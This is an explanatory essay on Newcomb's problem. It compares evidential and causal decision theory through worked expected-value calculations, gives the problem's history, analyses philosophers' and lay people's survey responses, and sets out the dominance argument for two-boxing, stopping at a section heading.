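# Newcomb's Problem and the Minority Case for One-Boxing

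## The two boxes and the two ways to calculate their value

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when outcomes are uncertain. A person must take either one box or two. A very good forecaster has already predicted the choice and, based on that prediction, has either put money in one of the boxes or left it empty. There is a short argument for each choice, and both arguments rely on principles that people use without trouble in everyday decisions. Philosophers treat the problem as a test between two theories of rational choice, evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT), which agree about most ordinary decisions but disagree here. Neal (2026) observes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that philosophers have not reached a consensus fifty-seven years after the problem first appeared in print.

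### The set-up

You are facing two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and you keep whatever is inside. Before you arrived, a being or device called the Predictor studied you and forecast your choice. If it forecast that you would take only the opaque box, it put the million in. If it forecast that you would take both, it left the opaque box empty. You know all of this and that the Predictor is usually right, but you do not know what it predicted.

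| | The Predictor forecast one-boxing | The Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) has a shorter version, in which the agent gets the uncertain box either way and decides only whether to take the $1,000 as well. Refusing the $1,000 looks very odd in this version, which is probably why some people find two-boxing too obvious to discuss.

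Most people first look for a way to avoid the choice, and much of the problem's detail is there to rule that out. Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, lists thirteen conditions and expects other writers on the problem to accept most of them. The Predictor examines you, makes its forecast and fills the boxes, and nobody can change the contents afterwards. You start to deliberate only after this, and you can take as long as you like. The order matters because any thinking you did before the Predictor had finished might influence its forecast, and therefore how much money it put in the boxes.

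The Predictor is also part of the physical world. It works from evidence about you, such as your history or measurements of your brain, and does not look into the future. Your choice cannot change what the Predictor has already done. The University of Notre Dame lecture *Newcomb's problem* points out that if your choice could do this, there would be no puzzle, because taking one box would cause the million to have been there, and everyone should take one box.

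The problem also rules out peeking and other tricks. It rules out tossing a coin too, because the Predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects you to choose at random.

The problem also assumes that you care only about the money, and that twice as much money is worth twice as much to you. You play once, so you have no reputation to build for later rounds. You believe the description of the set-up, including the Predictor's stated accuracy. Nothing else you know about yourself, not even an early leaning towards one box, gives you reason to expect the Predictor to do better or worse in your case. The Predictor's accuracy, p, is the probability that the prediction is right given your choice. The standard version assumes that p is the same for both choices.

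### From Livermore to *Scientific American*

William Newcomb was a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California. Benford (2010), writing with David Wolpert, dates the problem to 1960 and reports that Newcomb never published it but discussed it at length with philosophers and physicists. One of the physicists, Martin David Kruskal of Princeton, told the philosopher Robert Nozick about it in 1963. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), this happened at a cocktail party, which Nozick later called "the most consequential party I have attended". Nozick wrote about the problem in his dissertation and then in a 1969 paper, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", the first discussion of it in print. Both boxes were closed in that paper. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, say they make the $1,000 box transparent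 only because the problem is easier to explain that way, and most later writers also make it transparent.

The general public met the problem through Martin Gardner, who wrote the "Mathematical Games" column in *Scientific American*. His first column on it appeared in July 1973, according to the magazine's own archive list, Scientific American's *Martin Gardner*. Some reference works give March 1974, which is the date of his second. Gardner gave most of that second column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, to Nozick, who had read more than 650 pages of readers' letters. Of the first 148 letter writers who tried to solve the problem, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured two. Most of the rest held that the conditions were impossible or contradictory, and five recommended cheating. One reader from Los Altos suggested that, before choosing, you sell a bystander the contents of whatever you are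 about to take for $10,000.

### Expected value and dominance

The case for one box starts from expected value. To find the expected value of an act, you list the ways things might turn out, multiply the value of each by its probability, and add up the results. Suppose someone offers you a bet on a fair coin in which you win $5 on heads and lose $3 on tails. The expected value is ½ × $5 − ½ × $3 = $1, so if money is all you care about you should accept. (Decision theorists usually speak of expected *utility*, where utility measures how much an outcome is worth to the person choosing. With the assumption that money is worth its face value, dollars will do.)

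The case for taking both boxes starts from dominance, the principle that you should choose an act that is better in every possible state of the world. A state is a fact that affects what you get, and each column of the table above represents one. If the million is in the opaque box, taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both gets you $1,000 instead of nothing. You are $1,000 better off with both boxes in either state, so the argument doesn't require any probabilities.

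Dominance reasoning can mislead, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. His reasoning fails because whether he passes depends partly on whether he studies. For this reason, the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* requires the states in a decision table to be independent of the acts.

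In Newcomb's problem, the content of the opaque box is causally independent of your choice but not probabilistically independent of it, because once you know what somebody chose, you have a very good idea of what was in the box. In ordinary decisions, causal and probabilistic dependence usually occur together, so nobody has to say which one matters. EDT calculates the value of a choice using probabilistic dependence, and CDT uses causal dependence.

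### Two formulas

Under EDT you choose the act on whose performance, taken as evidence, the expected value is highest. You imagine learning that you have done the act and ask how well you would then expect things to go. For an act A and possible states X, with u standing for the value of an outcome:

V(A) = the sum, over all states X, of P(X | A) × u(A and X)

P(X | A), the conditional probability of X given A, is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of A. Richard Jeffrey based a general theory of decision on conditional probabilities in 1965, a few years before Nozick's paper.

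Under CDT you choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The simplest formula is the one that the philosopher David Lewis gave in 1981:

U(A) = the sum, over all hypotheses K, of P(K) × u(A and K)

Each K is what Lewis called a dependency hypothesis, a complete account of how the things you care about do and do not depend causally on what you do now. The important difference is that you weight each hypothesis by P(K), how likely you think it is, rather than by P(K | A), so the act you are considering does not change the weights.

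The student example shows how the calculations work when an act does affect the outcome. Suppose that passing is worth 100 to him, that studying lowers the value of either outcome by 10, and that his chance of passing is 0.9 if he studies and 0.4 if he does not. EDT gives studying 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (−10) = 80, and not studying 0.4 × 100 = 40. CDT uses three hypotheses: he would pass whether or not he studied (probability 0.4), he would pass only if he studied (0.5), or he would fail regardless (0.1). It gives studying 0.4 × 90 + 0.5 × 90 + 0.1 × (−10) = 80, and not studying 0.4 × 100 = 40. The theories agree because the correlation between studying and passing comes entirely from the effect of studying. The bad dominance argument no longer applies, because studying is better by 90 under the second hypothesis.

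There are other versions of CDT. In 1972, Robert Stalnaker proposed replacing the conditional probability of X given A with the probability of the conditional "if I were to do A, then X would be the case". Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed this proposal in 1978, calling the evidential quantity "value" (how welcome the news of the act would be) and the causal one "utility" (how well the act brings about what you want). Brian Skyrms separated the factors you can influence from the factors you cannot, and averaged over the factors you cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that all these versions yield the same recommendation in cases that meet their background assumptions, as Newcomb's problem does.

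### The numbers at 99 percent

Let p be 0.99. If you take only the opaque box, the probability that the million is there is 0.99. If you take both, it is 0.01. So EDT gives:

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(two boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

That is a ratio of ninety to one in favour of one box.

For CDT there are only two hypotheses that matter, that the opaque box is full and that it is empty, and your choice has no effect on which is true. Let q be the probability you give to its being full:

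U(one box) = q × $1,000,000

U(two boxes) = q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two boxes come out $1,000 ahead, whatever q is. The accuracy p does not appear in the comparison at all.

It does affect q, though. Your estimate of whether the box is full should depend on what you think the Predictor expected you to do, which in turn depends on what you expect to do. If r is the probability you give to taking one box, then q = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r). With p at 0.99, q should be about 0.99 if you are almost certain you will take one box, 0.5 if you think both choices equally likely, and about 0.01 if you are almost certain you will take both boxes.

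| | Value of one box | Value of two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| CDT, chooser all but certain to one-box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| CDT, chooser undecided | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| CDT, chooser all but certain to two-box | $10,000 | $11,000 |

In the bottom row, a confirmed two-boxer who follows CDT expects about $11,000, exactly what EDT predicts for him. He does not expect to outwit the Predictor, a point Nozick had to make to readers of Gardner's column who thought two-boxers were trying to. He disagrees with the evidentialist about the value of the act he is not going to perform, taking only the opaque box. He thinks it would have got him about $10,000 on average, because the opaque box is almost certainly empty and his choice does not affect what is in it. EDT puts the figure at $990,000, because people who take only that box nearly always find it full.

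The choice of columns can hide this disagreement. Schmidtz and Wright set out a second table for the same problem, with the columns "the Predictor is correct" and "the Predictor is mistaken". One-boxing gets you $1,000,000 in the first column and nothing in the second. Two-boxing gets you $1,000 in the first and $1,001,000 in the second. Neither act dominates in this table, and if the Predictor is right 90 percent of the time (their figure), one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing is worth $101,000. EDT gives the same values for the first table when you use conditional probabilities. CDT cannot use the second table in this way, because your choice affects whether the Predictor is correct. If the million is already in the box, for example, taking one box makes the prediction correct and taking both makes it mistaken.

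The question is whether dominance reasoning is still legitimate when the states are causally independent of your act but probabilistically tied to it. Nozick thought it was, and his reasons are part of the argument for taking both boxes.

### How accurate the Predictor has to be

Stories about Newcomb's problem tend to feature a nearly infallible Predictor, and many people suspect that the whole puzzle comes from that. It does not. Write L for the large prize and S for the small one. Under EDT, one box is worth pL. Two boxes are worth (1 − p)(L + S) + pS, which simplifies to (1 − p)L + S. One box is better when

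pL > (1 − p)L + S

and therefore when

p > ½ + S / (2L)

With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, EDT favors one-boxing when the Predictor's accuracy is above 0.5005. Many of the readers who wrote to Gardner worked out this threshold for themselves. At an accuracy of only 51 percent, EDT values one box at $510,000 and two at $491,000. CDT still values two boxes at $1,000 more than one, so the theories conflict at every accuracy above the threshold.

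The threshold depends only on the ratio of the prizes. In the Notre Dame lecture, the boxes hold $10 and $1,000, and the threshold is 0.505. If the prizes were $1,000 and $1,001, it would be about 0.9995, and EDT would agree with CDT about taking both boxes unless the Predictor were almost perfect. With the usual prizes of $1,000 and $1 million, even a weak correlation between one-boxing and the million outweighs the certain $1,000 you give up, on EDT's calculation.

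The derivation uses two of the assumptions in the fine print. One is that p is the same for both choices. If the Predictor is right about one-boxers with probability p₁ and about two-boxers with probability p₂, the condition becomes p₁ + p₂ > 1 + S/L, or 1.001 with the usual prizes. You can't tell from the overall success rate alone whether that holds. Suppose 99 percent of people take one box and the Predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone. It is right 99 percent of the time, but the million is in the box for everybody, so your choice is no evidence of what the box contains, and EDT also favours taking both. Neal credits the philosopher Isaac Levi with noticing in 1975 that "highly accurate" is ambiguous in this way, and replies that the natural reading is that the Predictor is skilled, with p high for both one-boxers and two-boxers.

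The other assumption is that value is proportional to the amount of money. Someone who urgently needs $1,000 to pay a debt might reasonably value it nine-tenths as much as $1,000,000, which would make their EDT threshold about 0.91. William Riker, a political scientist at Rochester, suggested to Gardner that one-boxers and two-boxers value money differently. Nozick answered that the two camps need not differ in their choices among ordinary gambles, where such a difference would show up. The dominance argument does not depend on how much you value money, provided that you prefer more to less.

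The low threshold also affects whether anyone could face the problem. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who has written at length on EDT, called a version with a 90 percent accurate Predictor a science-fictional situation that no real person will ever face. Neal disagrees, arguing that a Predictor could use today's technology and statistical patterns in how different people choose to predict accurately enough for EDT and CDT to recommend opposite choices. He thinks near-perfect prediction, however, would require the Predictor to simulate the chooser's thoughts.

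## How philosophers divide, and what their division is worth

Before Nozick published the problem, he tried it on friends and students. Almost all of them found the answer obvious, but they split about evenly over what it was, with each side "thinking that the opposing half is just being silly", a remark quoted in a review from the University of Notre Dame. Today, philosophers who work on decision theory lean heavily towards taking both boxes. Whether a newcomer should defer to them depends on why they lean that way.

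### The 2020 survey

The best count comes from Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. In October 2020 they invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 (23 percent) completed the survey. The invitations went to regular faculty at philosophy departments in six English-speaking countries and to philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. Newcomb's problem was one of 40 questions that went to everyone, and respondents could "accept" an answer or "lean toward" it.

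| Answer | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 334 | 31.2% |
| Two boxes | 418 | 39.0% |
| Other | 323 | 30.2% |

(The shares add up to slightly more than 100 percent because a few people endorsed more than one answer.)

Two-boxing is therefore the most common answer among philosophers but not a majority answer. The percentages also leave out about 700 people, two in five of those who completed the survey, who skipped the question or said they did not know the problem well enough. If you count them, 18.7 percent of respondents favour one box and 23.4 percent favour two.

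The 23 percent who took part in the survey may differ from those who didn't. For example, specialists in metaphysics and epistemology made up about one and a half times as large a share of respondents as of the profession. When Bourget and Chalmers reweight the answers by speciality and gender, the figures fall to 17.4 and 21.2 percent, so those two biases make little difference. Nobody knows how else the respondents differ from those who didn't take part.

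Decision theorists answer very differently. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a post on the web forum LessWrong by a convinced one-boxer, breaks the answers down by field. Of the 48 decision theorists who gave a view, 21 percent (about ten people) chose one box and 73 percent (35 people) chose two. Allowing for chance variation in a sample this small, the 95 percent confidence intervals are 12 to 34 percent for one-boxing and 59 to 83 percent for two-boxing. The two-boxing majority among specialists is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, unless one-boxers were much less inclined to fill in the survey. The size of the minority is much less certain, and could be anywhere from about one specialist in eight to one in three.

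### What changed after 2009

Bourget and Chalmers asked the same question in 2009, and 931 faculty members at 99 leading departments replied. Of these, 21.3 percent chose one box and 31.4 percent chose two. Both percentages are much higher in the 2020 headline figures, mostly because those figures leave out people who skipped the question or did not know the problem, who were counted as "other" in 2009. The 2020 survey also covered a much broader group of departments and made it easier to endorse several answers at once.

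For this reason Bourget and Chalmers made a separate comparison. They restricted the 2020 data to departments like those surveyed in 2009, counted only people who endorsed a single answer, and restored the skipped answers. They also looked at people from the 2009 target group who answered in 2020.

| | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable departments: one box | 21.3% | 20.1% |
| Comparable departments: two boxes | 31.4% | 31.2% |
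| Same people: one box | 23.1% | 21.7% |
| Same people: two boxes | 35.0% | 33.5% |

Among philosophers surveyed in both years, two-boxing's lead over one-boxing barely changed, from 11.9 percentage points in 2009 to 11.8 in 2020.

The specialists are harder to track because there are so few of them. Of the 31 decision theorists in 2009, eight chose one box and 19 chose two. Of the 22 in comparable departments in 2020, about five chose one box and 16 chose two. The LessWrong post tentatively reads this as a move further towards two-boxing, but a few retirements could produce the whole difference.

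### Other fields of philosophy

Here are some of the other specialities in the comparable departments, from the same post:

| Speciality | Respondents | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 22 | 23% | 73% |
| Gender, race and sexuality | 13 | 23% | 54% |
| Social and political philosophy | 62 | 19% | 48% |
| Epistemology | 129 | 32% | 47% |
| Metaphysics | 123 | 32% | 44% |
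| Normative ethics | 102 | 32% | 42% |
| Cognitive science | 50 | 32% | 36% |
| Aesthetics | 14 | 29% | 21% |
| Ancient Greek and Roman philosophy | 17 | 41% | 29% |

Two-boxers lead in 24 of the 26 fields other than decision theory. One-boxers lead in aesthetics, by about four people to three, and in ancient philosophy, by about seven to five. These margins are too small to be real evidence that any field favours one box. The post offers theories about why some fields do "better" than others, meaning they one-box more, but only as low-confidence guesses, and it adds that a single departmental email thread could have tipped some of the smaller groups.

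The gap between decision theorists and other philosophers is much better established. Bourget and Chalmers find that, among respondents who picked a side, 22.7 percent of decision theorists favour one box, compared with 46.1 percent of other philosophers. This is one of the survey's largest differences between specialists and non-specialists.

### People outside philosophy

Non-philosophers usually favour one box, at least when asked in the usual way. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reviews the older evidence and puts the final tally of Gardner's readers at 483 one-boxers out of 652, or 74 percent. That tally counts all the rest as two-boxers, although some of the early letter writers had rejected the problem as impossible. These readers had also seen arguments for both answers and chosen to write in, so they were not a random sample. In a controlled study by MacCrimmon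 and Larsson in 1979, 17 of 19 participants took one box.

The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky suspected that such people imagined their choice could affect a prediction already made. In 1992 they gave 40 participants a version in which a computer program predicted their choice from a database of earlier players. The transparent box held 20 points and the opaque box held either 250 or nothing. (With those prizes, EDT favours one box when accuracy is above 54 percent.) Of the participants, 65 percent took one box. Shafir and Tversky called this quasi-magical thinking, meaning that people act as if they could influence the prediction without believing that they can. Neal objects that the experiment was not a real Newcomb problem. The participants seem to have believed in the program's accuracy without good grounds, and nobody established whether they thought the stated accuracy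 still applied to them once they had made up their minds.

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* also reports two new experiments. Participants imagined a game show whose host offers them $1,000. A machine has already predicted whether they will accept, and has put $1 million in their bank account if it predicted that they would refuse. In the first experiment, 84 of 99 people (85 percent) refused the $1,000, which amounts to one-boxing. In the second, only 31 of 92 (34 percent) did.

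The researchers had added a sentence explaining that the machine collects its information before you arrive, recruited from a different website, and asked four comprehension questions instead of two, so that participants had to think about what happens when the machine is wrong. They think the questions mattered most, because Shafir and Tversky had included something like the extra sentence and still found that most people took one box. In their view, people tend to treat a very strong correlation as causal, and stop doing so once they have worked through the cases where the prediction fails.

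That is plausible but uncertain. In both experiments the researchers excluded about 71 percent of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks or comprehension questions, and people who pass four such questions may differ from people who pass two. The list of questions printed in the paper also repeats one outcome and omits the one in which the machine correctly predicts that you will take the $1,000. If that isn't a misprint, participants were never asked about the disappointing result that two-boxers nearly always get.

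One-boxing is even less common in everyday settings. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes a study in which 303 people read Newcomb-like stories about a job interview, a mobile data coupon and a freelancing platform. They chose the one-box option in 26.7 percent of cases when an AI system had made the prediction, in 36.6 percent when a human expert had, and in 10.6 percent when there was no prediction. So predictions make people more willing to give up a sure gain, but most people still take it.

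Lay answers therefore depend so much on the presentation that they are weak evidence for either theory. The second experiment casts doubt on the claim that most of us are natural one-boxers, which some people offer as a reason to accept EDT. But it doesn't provide a similar argument for CDT, because the lay two-boxers did not reason like causal decision theorists. The researchers asked participants to imagine waking up with no memory of what they had chosen. A causal decision theorist should hope to learn that she had refused the $1,000, since that would mean she was almost certainly rich. Of the 61 two-boxers in the second experiment, 56 hoped to learn that they had taken the $1,000.

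LessWrong is the one community where one-boxing is close to a consensus. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, a post on the forum, reports that 726 respondents to the forum's 2012 survey favored one box and 78 favored two, a ratio of more than nine to one. Another 379 were unsure, confused or gave no answer. Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, had argued forcefully there for one-boxing.

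### Why specialists favour two boxes

The simplest explanation is that decision theorists understand the problem better. There is a gradient that fits this. In the 2009 data, one-boxers made up 53 percent of philosophy undergraduates who picked a side, 40 percent of faculty and 30 percent of decision theorists. (Only 75 of the 217 undergraduates picked a side, so their 53 percent is compatible with an even split.)

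Selection would produce the same gradient. Someone who thinks CDT is obviously mistaken may be less keen to spend a career on a literature that mostly refines it, or may find it harder to get hired by the people who write it. The PhilPapers data contain a much more dramatic example of selection. About 78 percent of philosophers of religion who picked a side are theists, compared with 17 percent of other philosophers. Few atheists treat that as strong evidence for God, because they assume religious people are more likely to go into the philosophy of religion. Bourget and Chalmers warn that their data do not show whether specialising changes people's views or their views determine what they specialise in.

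Shared training is a third possibility. Students learn the problem from teachers and textbooks that already favour an answer. The 2012 LessWrong comparison, written by a one-boxer, raises this worry about both communities. Nearly all the posts on the forum had argued for one-boxing or assumed it, so the forum's nine-to-one majority might shrink if academic decision theorists joined and argued for two-boxing. The writer guesses that graduate students who read the computer science literature on programs that can inspect each other's code would shift towards one-boxing, but doubts that they would shift nearly as far as LessWrong has.

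The same people's answers were stable between 2009 and 2020. If long experience of philosophy gradually persuaded people to take both boxes, we would expect established philosophers to have moved in that direction. Whatever makes specialists different therefore probably acts early, in graduate school or in the choice of field. That fits selection and training, and it also fits expertise if people acquire it quickly. This is limited, indirect evidence, since very few of these people are decision theorists.

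Some lay people answer as they do because they misread the problem. They may one-box because they half believe that their choice affects the prediction, or two-box because they hope to outsmart the Predictor. Specialists make neither mistake, so misreading is a poor explanation of their answers.

One-boxers online also suggest that academic decision theorists two-box because they identify with their physical bodies, when they should identify with the pattern of thought that the Predictor has modelled. The LessWrong post on the 2020 results offers some evidence against this, though from a small sample. Of the 18 decision theorists who answered the question on personal identity, 12 (67 percent) held a psychological view, on which you survive wherever your mental life continues, compared with 44 percent of philosophers generally.

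### What the majority is evidence for

An expert majority is good evidence when the experts would probably have answered differently had the truth been different. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, but decision theorists get no such feedback about Newcomb's problem. Running the experiment wouldn't settle their dispute, because everyone already agrees that one-boxers would end up with more money. They disagree about whether that shows one-boxing is rational.

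The experts' independence also matters. Suppose each decision theorist has a 60 percent chance of being right and reaches a view independently. A vote of 35 to 10 would then make the odds in favour of two-boxing about 25,000 to one. If instead they all inherited their views from a single debate, and the winning side had a 60 percent chance of being right, the odds would be only three to two. The real figure must be somewhere in between, probably much nearer to three to two, given how closely opinion follows community.

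The majority is better evidence for a more modest claim, that the argument for two boxes contains no simple mistake. Decision theorists have had over fifty years to find one, and finding one would have brought a good deal of professional credit, but most of them still accept the argument. So a newcomer who thinks it contains an elementary blunder is probably wrong. The same goes for a newcomer who thinks one-boxers have merely misunderstood the problem, since roughly a fifth of specialists are one-boxers. Given this split, it would be hard to be 99.9 percent sure of either answer.

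### Choosing when you are unsure of the theory

That last point matters because, on one argument, anyone less than about 99.9 percent sure of CDT should take one box. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Nozick noted that people's answers change with the prizes. One-boxers waver when the transparent box holds almost as much as the opaque one might, and two-boxers waver when it holds one dollar. He concluded that both principles have some force, and proposed weighting the value each gives an act and choosing the act with the highest total. In a 2016 paper, William MacAskill treated the problem as one of uncertainty, in which the weights are your credences, or degrees of belief, in the theories.

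At an accuracy of 0.99, one box comes out $979,000 ahead under EDT, and two boxes come out $1,000 ahead under CDT. Let e be your credence in EDT, and suppose that the rest goes to CDT. One box has the higher total when

e × $979,000 > (1 − e) × $1,000

and therefore when e is greater than 1,000/980,000, or about 0.1 percent. You can be almost certain that CDT is correct and still find that you should take one box.

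With L for the large prize and S for the small one, the general condition is

e > S / ((2p − 1)L)

The required credence in EDT rises as the Predictor becomes less accurate. It is 0.5 percent at 60 percent accuracy and 5 percent at 51 percent accuracy. It also depends on the prizes in the way Nozick noticed. With $900,000 in the transparent box and a 99 percent accurate Predictor, you would need a credence of about 92 percent. With $1 in that box and the same Predictor, you would need about one in a million.

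The same formula applies to a different argument, which *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* credits to the philosopher Dilip Ninan. Suppose you are certain of CDT but think there is a small chance that your choice affects the box's contents. If it does, CDT calculates the values exactly as EDT does, so you should again take one box if that chance is above about 0.1 percent. Ninan thinks this may be why the one-box answer attracts people. The argument doesn't settle the original problem, which stipulates that your choice has no such effect, but it is harder to stipulate away uncertainty about which decision theory is correct.

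Most specialists seem unmoved by the argument, although the survey makes this hard to tell. Respondents could take "One box or two boxes?" to mean either which theory is right or what they would do with a million dollars at stake, and a cautious causal decision theorist might answer those two questions differently. In a separate LessWrong poll, a majority of respondents were at least 99 percent confident in one-boxing, but some of them may also have been hedging about what they would do rather than judging which theory is right.

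The main objection is that the $979,000 and the $1,000 measure different things. EDT's $979,000 is how much more money you should expect on learning that you took one box than on learning that you took two. CDT's $1,000 is how much better off taking both boxes makes you. A causal decision theorist can say that the $979,000 is not a benefit of one-boxing, so there is nothing to weigh against the $1,000. Also, multiplying all of a theory's values by ten would not change its ranking of acts, so the rankings alone don't determine how much a point on one scale is worth on the other.

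Defenders of the argument can reply that both theories start from the same values for outcomes and give the same figures in ordinary cases, such as the student deciding whether to study. It seems natural to keep the same scale when the theories disagree. The obvious alternative is to give them equal influence by treating the gap between the two acts as the same size under each theory. You would then take one box only if your credence in EDT were above one half. But the size of the prizes would then make no difference, and someone who slightly favoured CDT would have to take both boxes even for a single extra dollar.

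Even with a common scale, you have to accept that a theory you consider almost certainly false can decide what you do because the stakes are higher according to that theory. A two-boxer who rejects this needs another rule for acting under uncertainty about decision theory, one that justifies ignoring the view of one specialist in five.

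## The argument for taking both boxes

Most two-boxers defend their choice with a dominance argument. They could instead point out that CDT favours two boxes, but one-boxers typically reject CDT, so this would persuade nobody. For this reason, Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, look for an argument that doesn't mention expected value at all. With its steps spelled out, the standard one goes like this:

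1. The contents of the opaque box are fixed before you choose.
2. Your choice has no causal influence on them.
3. Whatever the contents are, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking one.
4. If one act is better than another in every possible state of the world, and you know that you cannot influence which state obtains, you should not choose the worse act.

It follows that you should take both boxes. The problem's description seems to guarantee the first three premises, so most of the dispute is about (4).

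### Why dominance needs the clause about influence

Without the words about influence, (4) is false, as both camps agree. That shortened version would support the student who "proved" that studying is pointless. If he will fail unless he studies, he can't pass without studying, even though that would be better than studying and passing.

Spencer and Wells use an extortionist to make the same point. He tells a moviegoer that he will smash her windshield unless she pays him $10, and she has excellent reason to believe him. A new windshield costs $1,000.

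| | Windshield intact | Windshield broken |
|---|---|---|
| She pays | −$10 | −$1,010 |
| She refuses | $0 | −$1,000 |

She should obviously pay, even though refusing is $10 better in each column. Refusing would put her in the right-hand column, where she loses $1,000, while paying would put her in the left-hand column, where she loses only $10. She should compare those two losses, even though they are in different columns.

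Comparing acts within a column is therefore safe only if the column would stay the same whichever act you chose. The statistician Leonard Savage gave an example in 1954 that meets this condition. A businessman is wondering whether to buy a property and thinks the next presidential election matters. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would. Since his purchase will not affect who wins, he should buy. Two-boxers say that the contents of the opaque box are like the election and unlike the windshield, because your choice does not affect them.

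### From one argument to a general theory

Premise (4) does not cover most decisions, because usually no act is better in every state. Anyone convinced by the two-box reasoning needs another rule for those decisions. Stalnaker suggested one in his 1972 letter to Lewis, later printed as Stalnaker (1980). He accepts that after taking both boxes you should bet against getting the million, and that if you had taken one box you should have bet on getting it. He sees no reason for regret, since by choosing differently you "could have changed only the fair betting odds, not the facts".

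Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, turned Stalnaker's rule into a full theory. Gibbard and Harper call its "if I were to do this" conditionals counterfactuals, and they weight each outcome by the probability of the matching one:

U(A) = the sum, over all outcomes O, of P(if I did A, O would result) × u(O)

In Newcomb's problem, "if I took one box, I would get $1,000,000" and "if I took both boxes, I would get $1,001,000" are each true exactly when the million is already there. The two conditionals therefore have the same probability, and the total for taking both boxes is $1,000 higher. More generally, when you can't influence the states, each state gets the same weight for every act, so an act that is better in every state has the higher total. Premise (4) thus follows from the theory.

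The formula assumes that there is always a fact about what would have resulted from an act you didn't perform. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow shows how the formula goes wrong when there is no such fact. Suppose you can buy a bet for $100 that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, then "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both false. Both get probability zero, so the formula values this terrible bet at zero, the same as refusing it.

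### Lewis's dependency hypotheses

Lewis denied that there is always such a fact, and he avoided the problem by having you assign probabilities to dependency hypotheses, his complete accounts of what does and does not depend causally on your choice. In simple cases a dependency hypothesis is a list with one entry for each act, giving the result the act would have. Newcomb's problem has four conceivable hypotheses:

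| Dependency hypothesis | If you took one box | If you took both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The million is there whatever you do | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| The box is empty whatever you do | $0 | $1,000 |
| The million is there only if you take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| The million is there only if you take both | $0 | $1,001,000 |

If you are sure that your choice doesn't influence the contents, you give the bottom two rows no probability, and taking both boxes is better in the other two. Ninan's argument about a small chance of influence amounts to giving some probability to the "only if you take one box" row.

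Dependency hypotheses also work in the extortionist case. The moviegoer can decide whether her windshield survives, but not what the extortionist would do in response to each choice. Under the hypothesis that he would do as he says, paying costs her $10 and refusing costs her $1,000. Since you never influence which dependency hypothesis is true, you can always use these hypotheses as the columns of a decision table.

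When an outcome depends on chance, Lewis let the hypotheses specify the chances. The relevant hypothesis about the coin is that if you bought the bet, you would have a 50% chance of losing $99 and a 50% chance of losing $100. This gives the bet its correct value of −$99.50.

### Joyce's version

In a 1999 book on the foundations of CDT, James Joyce worried that even the chances are sometimes indeterminate. Gallow quotes his example: if you were to have one more child than you ever actually do, what is the chance that she would become a dentist? Joyce thinks the actual facts don't determine an answer. He therefore built his theory on a more general operation called imaging, which Jordan Howard Sobel had also used.

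You start with the probabilities of all the ways the world might be. To evaluate an act, you take the probability of each world in which you don't perform it and move it to what would have been the case if you had. Suppose that the Predictor is 99 percent accurate and you are undecided. Your probabilities are then:

| | Million there | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | 49.5% | 0.5% |
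| You take both boxes | 0.5% | 49.5% |

To image on taking one box, you add each figure in the bottom row to the one above it, because changing your choice would not change the contents. The million then has a probability of 49.5 + 0.5 = 50 percent, so CDT values taking one box at $500,000 for an undecided chooser. EDT uses the conditional probability, which you get by deleting the bottom row and scaling up what is left. This gives the million a probability of 49.5/50 = 99 percent, so EDT values taking one box at $990,000.

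Lewis thought that EDT's way of choosing acts amounted to "an irrational policy of managing the news", in which you choose an act because it is a welcome sign about something you can't control.

Joyce also gave CDT a foundation like the one Jeffrey had given EDT. He proved a representation theorem, which shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions, such as consistency in ranking, chooses as if maximising expected utility for some set of probabilities and values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Joyce's theorem yields either theory, depending on how you interpret the probabilities. So CDT is as well founded mathematically as EDT, but the theorem gives no reason to follow one rather than the other.

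All these theories are about what you can influence, which is slightly different from what you cause. Gallow gives the example of a rock already flying toward a window that you want broken. If you throw your own rock, it will knock the first one aside and break the window. Your throw would cause the breakage, but the window will break whether you throw or not. CDT therefore gives you no reason to throw, so "choose the act with the best effects" is only a convenient summary of the theory.

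### The friend who can see inside

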